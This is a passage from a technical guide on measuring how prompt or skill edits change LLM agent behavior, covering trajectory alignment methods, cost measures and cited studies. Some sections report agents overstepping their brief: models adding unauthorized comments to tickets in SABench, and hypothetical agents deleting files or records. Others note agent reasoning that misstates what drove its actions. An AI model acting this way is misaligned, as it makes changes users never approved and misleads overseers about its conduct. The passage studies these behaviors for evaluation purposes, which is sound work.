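Twelve experts rated individual findings from the two systems at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5 and agreed very little with each other, so their ratings are hardly informative. An analysis costs about $44 on the shorter trajectories and $174 on the longest, which is a lot for checking one line of a skill.

### Convincing hypotheses that failed

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that people can't pick out good hypotheses by reading them. The paper studies how a model's behavior changed over training as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. One set of hypotheses came from a model that summarized whole games and then summarized the summaries. Another came from groups of related sparse autoencoder features.

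Three developers of the game environment rated the hypotheses without knowing their source. They considered 90% of the summarizer's hypotheses helpful, and 85% of those from grouped features. The researchers then gave judge models two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which was which, with and without a hypothesis. Only 3 of the summarizer's 14 hypotheses significantly improved their accuracy, compared with 26 of the 29 from grouped features. One that failed, about the agent submitting invalid orders because it misunderstood the rules, raised accuracy by 12.5 points, with a *p*-value of 0.70.

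The failed hypotheses may still be true. The excerpts were 250 tokens long and the games about 50,000, so graders would rarely see a change in long-term strategy. But a hypothesis that graders can't apply to the excerpts hasn't passed a test, even if it sounds insightful.

People also had trouble in a study with 32 volunteers, where 7 of 12 hypotheses from grouped features improved their guesses, but only 1 of 6 from the summarizer did. A hypothesis about negotiating in foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 points, partly because several excerpts contained no foreign language. The figures for individual hypotheses are very noisy because each is based on about 15 responses.

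Yan and colleagues also added ten of the hypotheses to an untrained model's prompt as instructions, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. The paper reports *p* = 0.006, but that matches 20 games per condition. The text describes ten, which would give about 0.06. Either way, giving a model a hypothesis as an instruction is a good way to test whether the behavior affects performance.

### What summaries miss

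The grouping step usually misses rare changes. If an edit makes an agent delete source files in 1% of runs, 200 pairs will contain about two cases. Two remarks among thousands are unlikely to form a group, so the grader will probably never test a hypothesis about deletion. The developer should therefore read the differences that didn't fit any group and use a script to search every trajectory for dangerous commands.

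A behavior can also be common in one situation but absent from the responses to the input suite. The Gemma model in the *Simple LLM Baselines* study had been trained to assume that the user is a woman, but neither pipeline detected this. The model did make this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding. However, only 57 of the 1,000 requests were likely to bring it out, and even on those the trained model showed it no more often than the original.

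A model can miss changes that are plainly visible in the outputs. When Dunlap and colleagues ran VibeCheck on answers by ChatGPT and by people, it found most of the differences that human annotators had listed, but not that ChatGPT may make up facts. The researchers attribute this omission to a weakness in the GPT model that proposed the traits. Using a model from a different company to propose them might help.

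A fixed list of behaviors is another safeguard, because the developer counts the same things after every edit, whether or not anyone expects them to change. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers a list of 10 broad actions, such as planning and retrieval, and 120 narrow ones. If the agent evaluated its own work less often after an edit, the counts would show the drop even if no summary mentioned it. But the counts would miss any behavior that isn't on the list, which a summary might include.

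Summaries also don't establish causes. A model might attribute the extra requests for confirmation to a new line about being careful with user files, when another new line caused them by making the agent run more commands that need approval. A control edit that leaves out the line about being careful would test that explanation.

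## At which step do two multi-step runs begin to differ?

Two runs of an agent usually begin to differ within the first few steps, even when both follow the same instructions. The first difference between a run of the old version and a run of the new one is therefore weak evidence about the edit's effect. To find where the edit takes effect, a developer has to match up the steps of the two runs, decide which differences matter, and check whether runs of different versions diverge earlier or more often than runs of the same version.

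### Matching the steps

Step 5 of one run need not correspond to step 5 of another. If an edit makes the agent run the tests first, every later step moves down by one, and a comparison by step number would report a difference everywhere. Here are two made-up trajectories for the release-notes skill:

| Step | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List merged pull requests (L) | Run the tests (T) |
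| 2 | Read a pull request (R) | List merged pull requests (L) |
| 3 | Write CHANGELOG.md (W) | Read a pull request (R) |
| 4 | | Read another pull request (R) |
| 5 | | Write CHANGELOG.md (W) |

No row matches, yet the new run contains every step of the old one in the same order.

*Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. Let *D(i, j)* be the distance between the first *i* steps of the old run and the first *j* steps of the new one. Then

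$$D(i,j)=\min\big\{D(i-1,j)+1,\;\;D(i,j-1)+1,\;\;D(i-1,j-1)+c_{ij}\big\}$$

where *c* is 0 if the two steps are the same and 1 if they differ. Filling in the values row by row gives:

| | Start | T | L | R | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **L** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **R** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **W** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom-right cell gives the distance, which is 2. Tracing the choices back from that cell matches L, R and W and leaves two insertions, the test run and one of the reads. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer run and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 1 − 2/5, or 0.6.

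*Sequence matching* finds the longest series of steps that both runs contain in the same order, allowing gaps. Here that series is L, R, W, and the unmatched steps are again the test run and one read. Text diff tools typically work the same way, but they compare lines instead of actions.

*Dynamic time warping* was developed for comparing speech at different speeds. One step can match several in a row, but every step has to match something. Both reads in the new run can match the single read in the old one, which adds nothing to the total, while the test run has to pair with L, which adds 1. The total is therefore 1 instead of 2. This works well when one run does the same thing at greater length, but it would also hide an agent reading a file ten times instead of once.

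### Which differences count?

All three methods need a rule for when two steps are the same. *Normalization* turns each entry in a raw log into a standard form, usually a type of action and a target. The example above treats both reads as R. If the target counted too, the old run would have no match for the second pull request, and the warping distance would rise from 1 to 2.

Comparing raw text is too strict a way to find where two runs begin to differ, because the first difference is often only a choice of words. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of one of their coding agents typically first differed at token 5 under its usual settings and at token 56 at temperature 0, both within the first 1% of the trajectory.

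Runs look more similar when only their tool names are compared. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, six models repeated 19 office tasks ten times each. The sequences of tool names had an average similarity of 0.87 by the edit-distance formula above, while the agreement between the tools' arguments was 0.69. Part of that gap comes from how the argument score is calculated, since it matches calls by step number and drops to zero when the tools differ. The paper also reports that 60% of first differences occurred in the first two calls, and recommends monitoring just those. But even the hard tasks averaged only three calls, which left little opportunity for a later first difference.

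Small decisions about how to normalize actions before comparing them can change the conclusion. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 50 tasks with de-identified patient records five times in each of four settings (two small models, each at two temperatures). Depending on the setting, the five runs took different actions on 28 to 50 of the tasks. The researchers found clinically different orders, such as a different dose, in only one setting. They would have found them in three if they had counted differences in the descriptive label that accompanies each medical code.

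They also point out that the chance of seeing at least one difference rises with the number of runs, so a rate from five runs isn't comparable with a rate from three. The share of *pairs* of runs that differ doesn't have this problem.

The list of actions can be built from the data instead of being fixed in advance. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) does this by repeatedly merging actions that often occur together, so that a common routine can count as a single action. This gives shorter sequences to compare, but a developer then has to use the same list for both versions.

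### Counterfactual Trace Auditing

*Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (CTA) applies these ideas to skills. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49 programming tasks, once with a skill and once without. Their software then processes each pair of logs in four stages:

1. It converts each log into five types of event: read, write, execute, search and think.
2. It divides the events into five phases. *Orientation* is everything before the first write, and *implementation* is the writing itself. *Validation* covers tests and builds, *debugging* covers edits after a failed test, and *finalization* covers whatever the agent does at the end.
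3. It aligns the two runs at two levels. Dynamic time warping matches the phases, at a cost of 0 for two phases of the same type and 1 otherwise. Within matched phases, the software looks for *intent windows*, each of which consists of a piece of written reasoning and the actions that follow it. Two windows match if their reasoning uses sufficiently similar words, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. If the actions in matched windows differ, the software writes a *divergence record*.
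4. It applies fixed rules that label the records with patterns of influence.

A divergence record gives the phase, the actions in each run and the kind of difference. The agents may have worked on different targets, written different content to the same target, or had different outcomes from similar actions, or one agent may have taken an action that the other didn't.

Alignment tends to miss one-sided actions because they have no counterpart in the other run. A separate pass therefore looks for files that the agent wrote with the skill and never touched without it. One-sided actions account for 112 of the 696 divergences. The pass works in only one direction, so it would miss a file that the agent wrote only without the skill. Developers should run it in both directions, because an edit can also make an agent stop producing something.

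The five patterns are as follows, with counts calculated from the averages in the paper:

| Pattern | What the rule looks for | Paper's verdict | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural scaffolding | The agent follows steps from the skill that the other run leaves out | Helpful | 11 |
| Edge-case prompting | The agent adds checks for special cases that the skill lists | Helpful | 186 |
| Redundant exploration | The agent does more work and ends up with much the same result | Neutral | 42 |
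| Surface anchoring | The agent copies text from the skill that doesn't fit the project | Harmful | 184 |
| Concept bleed | The agent adds files or content that the task didn't ask for | Harmful | 99 |

That makes 522 instances. A divergence can have several labels or none, so this isn't a count of divergences.

The average pass rate rose by 0.3 points and didn't change on 45 of the 49 tasks. Without a skill, the agent already passed at least 90% of the tests on 37 tasks, which left little room for improvement. The logs still contain about 14 divergences per task, which a comparison of pass rates alone would miss.

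Most of these first differences came early, with 44% in orientation and 40% in implementation. The paper suggests that skills change what an agent pays attention to more than how it recovers from errors. Another possible explanation is that those two phases contain most of the actions. The software failed to identify phases in 16 tasks and treated everything in them as implementation. Without those tasks, the early share is 79%.

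### How much of that did the skills cause?

The researchers ran each condition only once, so they can't tell how many of the 696 divergences are due to chance. If, for example, two runs without a skill also differed in ten places per task, the skills would account for only about four of the 14 divergences per task. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't control for random sampling and calls its results descriptive. But its abstract says that the skills "substantially reshape agent behavior", which these data can't establish.

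One of the paper's examples looks a lot like ordinary variation. On a task involving the programming language Clojure, the two agents ran almost entirely different searches, then produced roughly equivalent code with the same pass rate. The skill's tool recommendations may have influenced the searches, but Bjarnason and colleagues' unchanged agents also searched differently from run to run.

The labels are somewhat better evidence than the raw divergences. Surface anchoring requires a sequence of at least three words that appears in both the skill and the agent's output but not in the other run. A long or unusual sequence is unlikely to match by chance, though a common line of code could easily do so. Extra files are more likely to appear by chance. Comparing two runs without the skill would show how many patterns the rules find by chance.

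Nobody compared the labels with human judgments either, and some of them look wrong. On a task about writing safer shell scripts, the agent copied a header from the skill that makes a script stop when a command fails. The software recorded ten instances of surface anchoring, a supposedly harmful pattern, but the task's pass rate rose by 18.2 points. That header is standard in shell scripts, so the rule seems to flag copying whether or not the text fits the project.

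The rules also missed the only task on which the pass rate fell, which was about organizing prompts. The agent passed every test without the skill and 80% with it. CTA recorded nine divergences but detected none of the five patterns. The researchers call this failure *premature closure*. They say the skill's procedure ended with a step to commit and document the work, and the agent stopped there, while the agent without the skill kept checking.

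The logs only partly support this explanation. The agent with the skill ran the test suite, then reran its script and looked at the results, but it did less checking than the other agent. With one run per condition, we can't tell whether the skill caused the early stop. A developer could run both conditions ten times and count the checks the agent makes after its last edit, which needs no new pattern and no alignment.

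### Aligning failed runs with successful ones

*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceProbe, which compares coding agents with different models or harnesses. It would also work for two versions of a prompt. In the paper's opening example, two agents fixed the same bug, but one took 10 steps and the other took 49, failing repeatedly along the way.

TraceProbe sorts actions into nine types: file read, file write, search, command, starting a sub-agent, planning, navigation, fetching and reasoning. It also labels each action's effect. For example, a write *survived* if it lasted to the end of the run, and was *reverted* if the agent later overwrote it. TraceProbe then uses sequence matching to align the run with a reference run. Two actions can match only if their types, targets and effects are compatible, so a failed command doesn't match a successful one.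 The matching is looser for reads and searches outside the files that the correct fix changes, so that harmless exploration doesn't count as a difference.

A *divergence span* is an unbroken block of actions that are unmatched or out of order. TraceProbe groups the evidence from these spans into three areas: *file selection* (where the agent looked and wrote), *edit stability* (rewrites and repeated failures), and *completion behavior* (dead ends and inefficient ordering).

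Shu and colleagues collected 2,500 runs, with five agents attempting 500 software tasks once each. They compared failed runs with another agent's successful run on the same task. In a separate analysis, they compared runs by two harnesses using the same model, whether or not the compared run had failed. Putting the two sets of results together shows how informative each difference is:

| Share of comparisons with a notable difference | GPT-5.4, failed runs | GPT-5.4, all runs | Opus 4.6, failed runs | Opus 4.6, all runs |
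|---|---|---|---|---|
| File selection | 95.0% | 93.0% | 38.5% | 18.6% |
| Edit stability | 37.6% | 31.4% | 15.4% | 13.2% |
| Completion behavior | 57.4% | 47.0% | 38.5% | 13.6% |

With GPT-5.4, the two harnesses led the agent to different files nearly every time, so a difference in files hardly helps explain a failure. With Opus 4.6, differences in files and completion were much more common among failures. Shu and colleagues conclude that file choice is too coarse to separate success from failure, which fits the GPT-5.4 results better than the Opus ones.

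They therefore also checked which *function* the agent worked on. When a failed run differed from the successful one in this way, the difference typically appeared about 20 steps before the end, early enough for someone to inspect or interrupt the run. Between 17% and 52% of failed runs had such a difference, depending on the pair of agents. There is no matching figure for all runs, so we don't know how often successful runs differ in the same way.

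Some signs of failure also appear within a single run. TraceProbe reports a *search loop* when an agent reads or searches at least ten times in a row without writing or testing anything. Search loops occurred in 56% of failed runs and 41% of successful ones. They were also more common on hard tasks, which explains at least part of the gap.

The choice of reference run matters more for some differences than for others. Replacing the usual reference with the shortest successful run on each task changed the verdict on file selection in 0.7% of comparisons, on completion behavior in 8.7%, and on edit stability in 22.1%. A developer who compares every new run with the same old run could therefore be misled about how often the agent rewrites its own work. Using several old runs as references would help.

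### When the task is reworded

*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) measures how far a small change in the input spreads through a run. Its measures can also be used to compare two versions of a prompt, but its numbers don't estimate the effect of a prompt edit because the experiments rewrote the task, not the agent's instructions.

The study changed math and trivia questions in two ways that should not affect the answer. One was to rewrite the content by paraphrasing the question or swapping in synonyms. The other was to change the presentation by reordering sentences, changing the layout or adding an irrelevant sentence. Across 68 combinations of model, benchmark and agent design, rewriting the content changed the final answer more often than changing the presentation did, by an average of 19.7 percentage points. Both kinds of change were compared with the same original run, so ordinary variation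 affects both and doesn't explain the gap. The gap may still depend on the scoring. When a second judge model re-scored a sample of the decisions, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 combinations, compared with 64 of 68 originally.

Zhang and Guo align the steps of two trajectories by number. They record the first step that differs and the *cascade depth*, which is the number of consecutive later steps that don't match any remaining step of the original run. The cascade depth is lower when a run takes a detour and returns to the original path than when it changes approach.

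In 1,800 runs of a held-out model, Qwen2.5-14B, rewriting the content usually left the agent's first action the same. From step 2, however, the agent's written reasoning was less similar to the original than after a change of presentation, by about 6 to 9 points at steps 2 to 4. The cascade was also 0.17 steps deeper. The paper calls this *stealth divergence* because someone who checked only the first action would see nothing wrong.

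The pattern is worth looking for, but the evidence that it explains changed answers is weak. A difference of 0.17 steps amounts to one extra step in every six runs. In the main set of models, the cascade was clearly deeper on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but not on the harder math or trivia questions. On Qwen2.5-14B, where the drift in reasoning appeared, content rewrites changed the final answer only about one percentage point more often than presentation changes did.

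### How far do identical inputs diverge?

In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) give the clearest picture of ordinary variation between runs. They studied a deployed assistant that searches product documentation before answering, and decides what to search for, how many searches to run at once and when to stop. They ran each of 739 questions ten times without changing the model, tools, documents or settings.

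With nothing edited between runs, the assistant found the right page at least once in ten runs for 69.4% of questions, and in all ten runs for 50.9%. Ten runs make 45 pairs per question, or 33,255 pairs in total. A judge model classified the two answers as not equivalent in 8,092 pairs, about a quarter of the total.

For each of these pairs, the researchers aligned the two logs and classified the first difference:

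| First difference | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Different tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Different searches | 43.9% |
| Different written reasoning | 17.0% |
| One run takes more steps | 12.2% |
| Same process, different answer | 18.0% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The most common single difference was the number of searches in the first round, which accounted for 20.1% of pairs. When one user asked about admin and usage reporting, for example, one run started with four searches and another with three.

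The order of searches made at the same time doesn't matter, so the researchers match the two most similar queries first, then the next most similar, and so on. The searches count as different if the worst match has a word similarity below 0.40. The researchers warn that the shares depend on the thresholds they chose, and they didn't test others. About a tenth of all pairs of runs are in the "different searches" row only because small differences in wording added up, though no single step clearly differed.

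The 18% with the same process include some serious contradictions. In one pair, one answer was that users can't reset a production sandbox, and the other was that they can, with caution. In 185 pairs, the answers had contradictory facts with no earlier difference in the logs. Comparing steps can't detect this kind of change, so a developer still has to compare the answers.

These shares are the baseline for judging an edit to such a system. If, among pairs of runs that agree through step 1, two old runs differ at step 2 in 20% of pairs but an old run and a new run differ there in 60%, the edit probably takes effect at step 2. If both figures are 40% at step 5, the differences there are probably noise. This comparison uses only the logs from repeated runs, which the developer needs anyway.

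### What the first difference can't show

The first difference between two runs isn't necessarily the cause of their different results. Gupta and colleagues call retrieval planning the main cause of inconsistency, but they classified only pairs of runs with different answers. If pairs with the same answer start with different numbers of searches just as often, the number of searches wouldn't explain why answers differ. They list constraining the first searches to test this as future work.

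An early difference between two runs may not explain why their outcomes differ. In an example from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs at temperature 0 produced the same 93 tokens while working on a class in the web framework Django. Then one wrote "Let me search" and the other wrote "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and failed the task, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues present this as a small difference that grew into opposite outcomes. But the failed run had found the correct file. It failed because it inserted the new code in the wrong place, and it might have done that after the broader search too.

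Larger samples also suggest that early differences predict little. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 100 tasks and tested how well agreement between runs predicted whether the majority answer was correct. Agreement at step 2 scored 0.49 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, while agreement between the final answers scored 0.62 to 0.78.

It may help to look for the first *lasting* difference instead. *Adaptive Semantic Branching* (2026) aligns two pieces of step-by-step reasoning with dynamic time warping, which gives each of the *m* steps a similarity *s* to its match. For every possible split after step *k*, let *b* be the average similarity up to the split and *a* the average after it. The method gives each split the score

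$$J(k)=(b-a)\sqrt{\tfrac{k}{m}\left(1-\tfrac{k}{m}\right)}$$

and chooses the split with the highest one. The square root favors splits near the middle. With made-up similarities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, the first drop is at step 2. But *J* is highest at *k* = 3 (0.25, compared with 0.17 at *k* = 1), so the method passes over the brief detour and places the divergence after step 3. The paper uses this to generate better reasoning, not to compare prompts, and a lasting difference still isn't proof of a cause.

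Asking a model to find the decisive step is unreliable. In *SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), two models examined 43 software issues that an agent had fixed in some runs but not in others. For each issue, the models looked for the first meaningful decision that differed between a successful run and a similar failed one. GPT-5.6-Sol found a usable decision in 26 issues and GLM-5.1 in 31, but only 20 issues were on both lists. Choosing 26 and 31 issues at random would produce an overlap of about 19. Oderinwale likewise found almost no agreement between models from different companies when they classified differences between runs.

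SWE-Trail also includes a more direct test, though it uses it to collect training data. When the agent reaches a promising decision, the system restores two copies of the same conversation and files and tries a different action in each. A developer could do this at the step where an old run and a new run first differ, letting the agent continue several times from each action. Both branches should use the same instructions from then on, so that later effects of the edit aren't mixed with the effect of the action. If both actions lead to the same success rate, the difference at that step probably didn't affect the outcome.

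Equivalent routes can also look different. In an example from *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), one run books a hotel and then a flight, and another books the flight first. Both end with a confirmed trip, but a comparison by step number finds a contradiction at each of the first two steps. Alignment doesn't fully solve this, because all three methods described above preserve order and so can match the hotel bookings or the flight bookings, but not both. A developer who knows that the order is irrelevant can compare the two runs as unordered lists of actions. That would be a mistake for the edit "Run the tests first.", because that edit is meant to change the order.

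An agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. CTA uses that reasoning to select which actions to compare, and AgentDiff measures drift in the reasoning itself. Oderinwale scored how precisely models' reasoning matched what they did. Claude 4 scored 0.50, slightly below the 0.54 for shuffled reasoning, while the older Claude 3.5 scored 0.86 against a baseline of 0.73. If an edit changes only how an agent explains itself, a method that relies on the explanations could report a change in behavior that never happened. It could also miss a real change if the agent gives the same reason for a different action.

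## What does each version read, spend and alter besides the result?

Two versions of a prompt can produce equally good results even if one uses twice as many tokens or alters files nobody asked it to change. A run's *footprint* is everything it reads, uses or changes besides its result. A program can count most of this without a judge model. But the counts don't show whether extra activity was useful, and judging whether a file change was acceptable requires some definition of what the user allowed.

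The measures fall into three groups:

| Group | Measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Input and output tokens, money, time, turns | Usage records and the harness's log |
| Activity | Tool calls, files read and written, tests run, repeated failures | The trajectory |
| Effects on state | Files, records or messages created, changed or deleted, including changes the user didn't authorize | Snapshots from before and after the run, plus the log of tool calls |

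A longer prompt may not increase overall consumption, so consumption needs to be measured directly. In the sandbox tests described earlier, the longer skills didn't detectably raise total token use.

### Comparing footprints task by task

Let *m̄ᵢ* be the average of some measure, such as input tokens, over repeated trials on task *i*. The paired ratio for that task is the new version's average divided by the old one's. The geometric mean combines the ratios of all *n* tasks, so that a doubling on one task and a halving on another cancel out:

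$$r_i=\frac{\bar m_i^{\text{new}}}{\bar m_i^{\text{old}}},\qquad R=\exp\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln r_i\Big)$$

The alternative is to add up the averages first and take a single *pooled* ratio. The two can disagree, as in this made-up example:

| | Old version | New version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small task | 10,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 2.0 |
| Large task | 1,000,000 tokens | 900,000 tokens | 0.9 |
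| Geometric mean | | | 1.34 |
| Pooled | 1,010,000 tokens | 920,000 tokens | 0.91 |

The pooled ratio is better for predicting the bill if the suite has the same mix of tasks as real use, while the geometric mean is better for describing a typical task. For measures that are often zero, such as repeated failures, a ratio doesn't work, so the developer needs the difference instead.

### A model design from a study of clean code

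Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) give a good example of paired footprint measurement in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* They changed the code base and kept the prompt fixed, but the same design would work for a prompt edit.

The researchers built six pairs of repositories that behave the same but differ in tidiness. For three pairs, an agent made a clean repository messier, for instance by duplicating logic, and for the other three, an agent cleaned up a messy one. They measured tidiness by the number of rule violations found by SonarQube, a code checker made by their employer. They wrote 33 tasks that describe only the desired behavior and name no files, so the agent had to find the relevant files itself. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did each task ten times in each repository of a pair, for 660 trials in total.

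| Measure | Cleaner side compared with messier |
|---|---|
| Hidden tests passed | −0.9 points |
| Input tokens | −7.1% |
| Output tokens | −8.5% |
| Characters of written reasoning | −11.1% |
| Turns | −7.0% |
| Turns before the first edit | −3.6% |
| Characters before the first edit | −4.6% |
| Files read | +3.2% |
| Returns to a file already edited | −33.8% |
| Lines edited | −3.2% |

All of these differences except the pass rate are pooled. The study also includes six calibration tasks in parts of the code where the two sides are identical, a feature worth copying. On those tasks, the agent used 3.8% more input tokens on the cleaner side, by chance. The 7.1% reduction is not very large compared with that chance difference, even though six tasks give a noisier estimate than 33. On the other 27 tasks, the cleaner side used fewer input tokens on 16 and more on 11, and coin flips would produce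 a split at least that uneven 44% of the time. The token reduction is therefore doubtful, but the drop in returns to edited files is more convincing because it appeared in all six repositories.

Trivedi and Schmitt also checked whether the two sides differed unintentionally in their number of comments. In one pair, the cleaner side had about 8,000 more comment lines. After they evened out the comments, its input tokens went from 1.2% above the messier side's to 18.0% below, with five trials per task. An edit that adds a rule and three paragraphs of explanation would need a similar control.

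### Averages hide the expensive runs

Before averaging, the researchers dropped every trial that was more than 50% above or below the median for the same task and side, which removed 9.7% of trials. Dropping them makes the averages steadier but is a bad idea when reviewing an edit, because they include the trials that used the most tokens. Token use varies a lot even when nothing changes. On one task, ten trials on the same code used between 1.4 and 10.6 million input tokens.

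Suppose an edit makes 5% of runs loop and cost 20 times as much as a normal run. The average cost nearly doubles, but the median barely moves, and the filter would delete all of the looping runs. A developer should therefore look at the median, the unfiltered average and the few most expensive runs under each version. Ten trials of one task are too few to show how often it loops, but a whole suite may contain several cases.

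### Is extra activity waste or care?

Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analyzed 143,209 runs of coding agents using six measures:

- **Actions:** all tool calls the agent attempted, including rejected ones.
- **Exploration share:** the share of executed actions spent looking around, searching and reading.
- **Writes:** successful changes to files other than tests.
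- **Test runs:** how often the agent ran the project's tests.
- **Repeated failures:** how often a failed command failed again immediately, in the same form. If command A fails twice, B fails, A succeeds and A fails once more, the count is one.
- **Unproductive tail:** actions after the last successful write or passing test, whichever came later.

The study compared models, harnesses and effort settings, not prompts, but its comparison of an agent with itself applies to prompts too. It repeatedly split the runs of one unchanged agent into two halves and tested whether the halves differed on each of the six measures. At least one measure differed significantly in 31% of splits, but three or more did in only 0.78%. When two different models had nearly equal success rates in the same harness, three or more measures differed in 96.7% of pairs. Two versions of a prompt will usually differ less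 than two models do, so one significant change among six measures is fairly weak evidence that a new prompt changed the agent's behavior.

A higher action count can also be a good sign. When the researchers raised the effort setting of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code from lowest to highest, the average number of actions rose from 31.3 to 54.4. More than half of the extra actions were exploration and reading. The share of runs in which the agent reviewed its changes after its last write rose from 12.7% to 66.8%, while the unproductive tail hardly changed. The agent seems to have worked more carefully, although the counts alone can't show whether the reviews caught any mistakes.

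Some of the measures' names assume that extra work is wasted. The "unproductive" tail, for example, includes any review the agent does after the last passing test. Trivedi and Schmitt interpret a return to an edited file as uncertainty about the edit, but it could also be a sensible check. Before calling an increase wasteful, a developer should read a few of the longer runs to see whether the extra steps led to any corrections.

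The counts also contain errors. The program that sorted the actions by type agreed with a panel of six language models in 82.4% of the cases where the panel gave a clear answer. Badertdinov and Golubev didn't check the repeated-failure and tail counts this way.

### The same knowledge in one file or several

Anthropic recommends that skill authors keep SKILL.md short and move details into linked files. *SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this changes an agent's behavior when the knowledge stays the same.

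They started with the skills from the SkillsBench benchmark. For each task, an agent first merged the skills into one flat file, keeping the commands, scripts, thresholds and warnings. It then reorganized that file into a short root file with links to supporting files. Working from the flat file rather than the original skills made the two versions less likely to differ in content.

The researchers checked in three stages whether the two sets of skills were equivalent. Programs first tested whether every linked file was reachable and whether any commands or rules had disappeared. GPT-5.4 then answered 968 checklist questions about the two sets, such as whether a version preserved the important warnings, and answered no to three. Finally, people reviewed those three cases and accepted them. The paper acknowledges that these checks can't rule out small differences in wording or emphasis.

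The main experiment used 82 tasks, after the researchers excluded two that needed outside credentials and four whose flat files were extremely long. GPT-5.4 in the Codex harness attempted each task five times with no skill, five times with the flat file and five with the linked files, for 410 trials per condition.

| Per run | Flat file | Linked files |
|---|---|---|
| Skill resources touched | 1.18 | 3.85 |
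| Times the agent put a resource to use | 1.33 | 3.92 |
| Share of steps that involve the skill | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Share of those steps in the last third of the run | 8.5% | 15.5% |

Splitting the file raises the count in the first row even if the agent reads no more than before, because an agent can read everything in a single file by touching one resource. The later rows are more informative. With linked files, the agent went back to the skill while writing, testing and repairing its work, instead of reading it once at the start. A judge model decided whether the agent had used a resource, and nobody compared its labels with human ones.

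The linked version passed 189 trials and the flat one 172, a gain of 4.1 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about −2 to +10 points, so the data don't show that linked files help. The linked version did better on 23 tasks, worse on 15 and the same on 44.

Chen and colleagues describe some of the extremes among 82 tasks. On a task about reproducing a machine learning method, the agent went from passing none of five attempts to passing all five after the root file directed it to a relevant reference. On a video indexing task, passes fell from five to two because the agent spent its time repairing file paths and debugging slow speech recognition, which the researchers call a "fanout tax". They picked these cases by hand, so their explanations are only suggestive. Still, the video task shows that an agent can touch more resources and get a worse result.

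### Cost per successful run

Cost per attempt makes a version look good if it gives up early. A fairer measure divides the cost of all attempts, including the failed ones, by the number of successes:

$$\text{cost per success}=\frac{\text{total cost of all attempts}}{\text{number of successes}}=\frac{\text{average cost per attempt}}{\text{success rate}}$$

*SkillJuror* reports the numbers for a comparison:

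| | No skill | Flat file | Linked files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes out of 410 | 119 | 172 | 189 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.60 | $0.54 | $0.61 |
| Cost per pass | $2.05 | $1.28 | $1.31 |
| Minutes per attempt | 8.6 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| Minutes per pass | 29.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |

The version with linked files cost $0.61 per attempt and succeeded 46.1% of the time, so each pass cost about $1.32, which matches the table apart from rounding. It cost 13% more per attempt than the flat file but passed 10% more often, so the cost per pass was nearly the same. An attempt without a skill cost about as much as one with linked files, but a pass cost 56% more.

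The original skills, before any rewriting, passed 172 trials, as many as the flat file. But they cost $1.68 per pass, 31% more than the flat file, and a comparison of success rates would not show this difference.

A version can use fewer tokens and still cost more. The linked version used slightly fewer tokens per pass than the flat one (0.21 million against 0.22 million) but cost slightly more. The token figure leaves out cached input, which is text the provider has recently processed and charges for at a tenth of the normal price. It also counts input and output tokens equally, although output tokens cost six times as much.

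Cost per success is also limited because it assumes that failed runs are easy to recognize and do no damage. If a failed run deletes customer records, the lost data matters far more to the developer than the cost of the tokens.

### Did the agent change anything it shouldn't have?

A *state diff* compares the files or records before a run with those after it. To find unwanted changes, a developer also needs a list of what was allowed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) formalizes this in SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Let *W* be the set of successful writes in a run and *A* the set of writes that the request authorizes. The unauthorized writes are

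$$W\setminus A$$

that is, everything in *W* that isn't in *A*. In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint, so *A* contains a reply to that email. (Marking the email as read is also fine.) There is also an open support ticket about the same problem. Four of the eleven models answered the email and then added a comment to the ticket. A check of the goal alone would pass those runs, but the comment is an unauthorized write.

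Each model attempted each task once, for 2,211 runs. Unauthorized writes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal. The second figure counts every run on 45 ambiguous tasks as having reached the goal, because the right response to those tasks is to ask a question and they have no goal condition. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized write.

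The rate also depends on which writes count as overreach. If only writes visible outside the organization count, the overall rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%. Three human annotators judged whether 106 of the writes were authorized, without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those, but reached no clear majority on the other 28. An edit that makes an agent more likely to comment on related tickets might therefore count as overreach for one team and good service for another.

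### When the success check misses the damage

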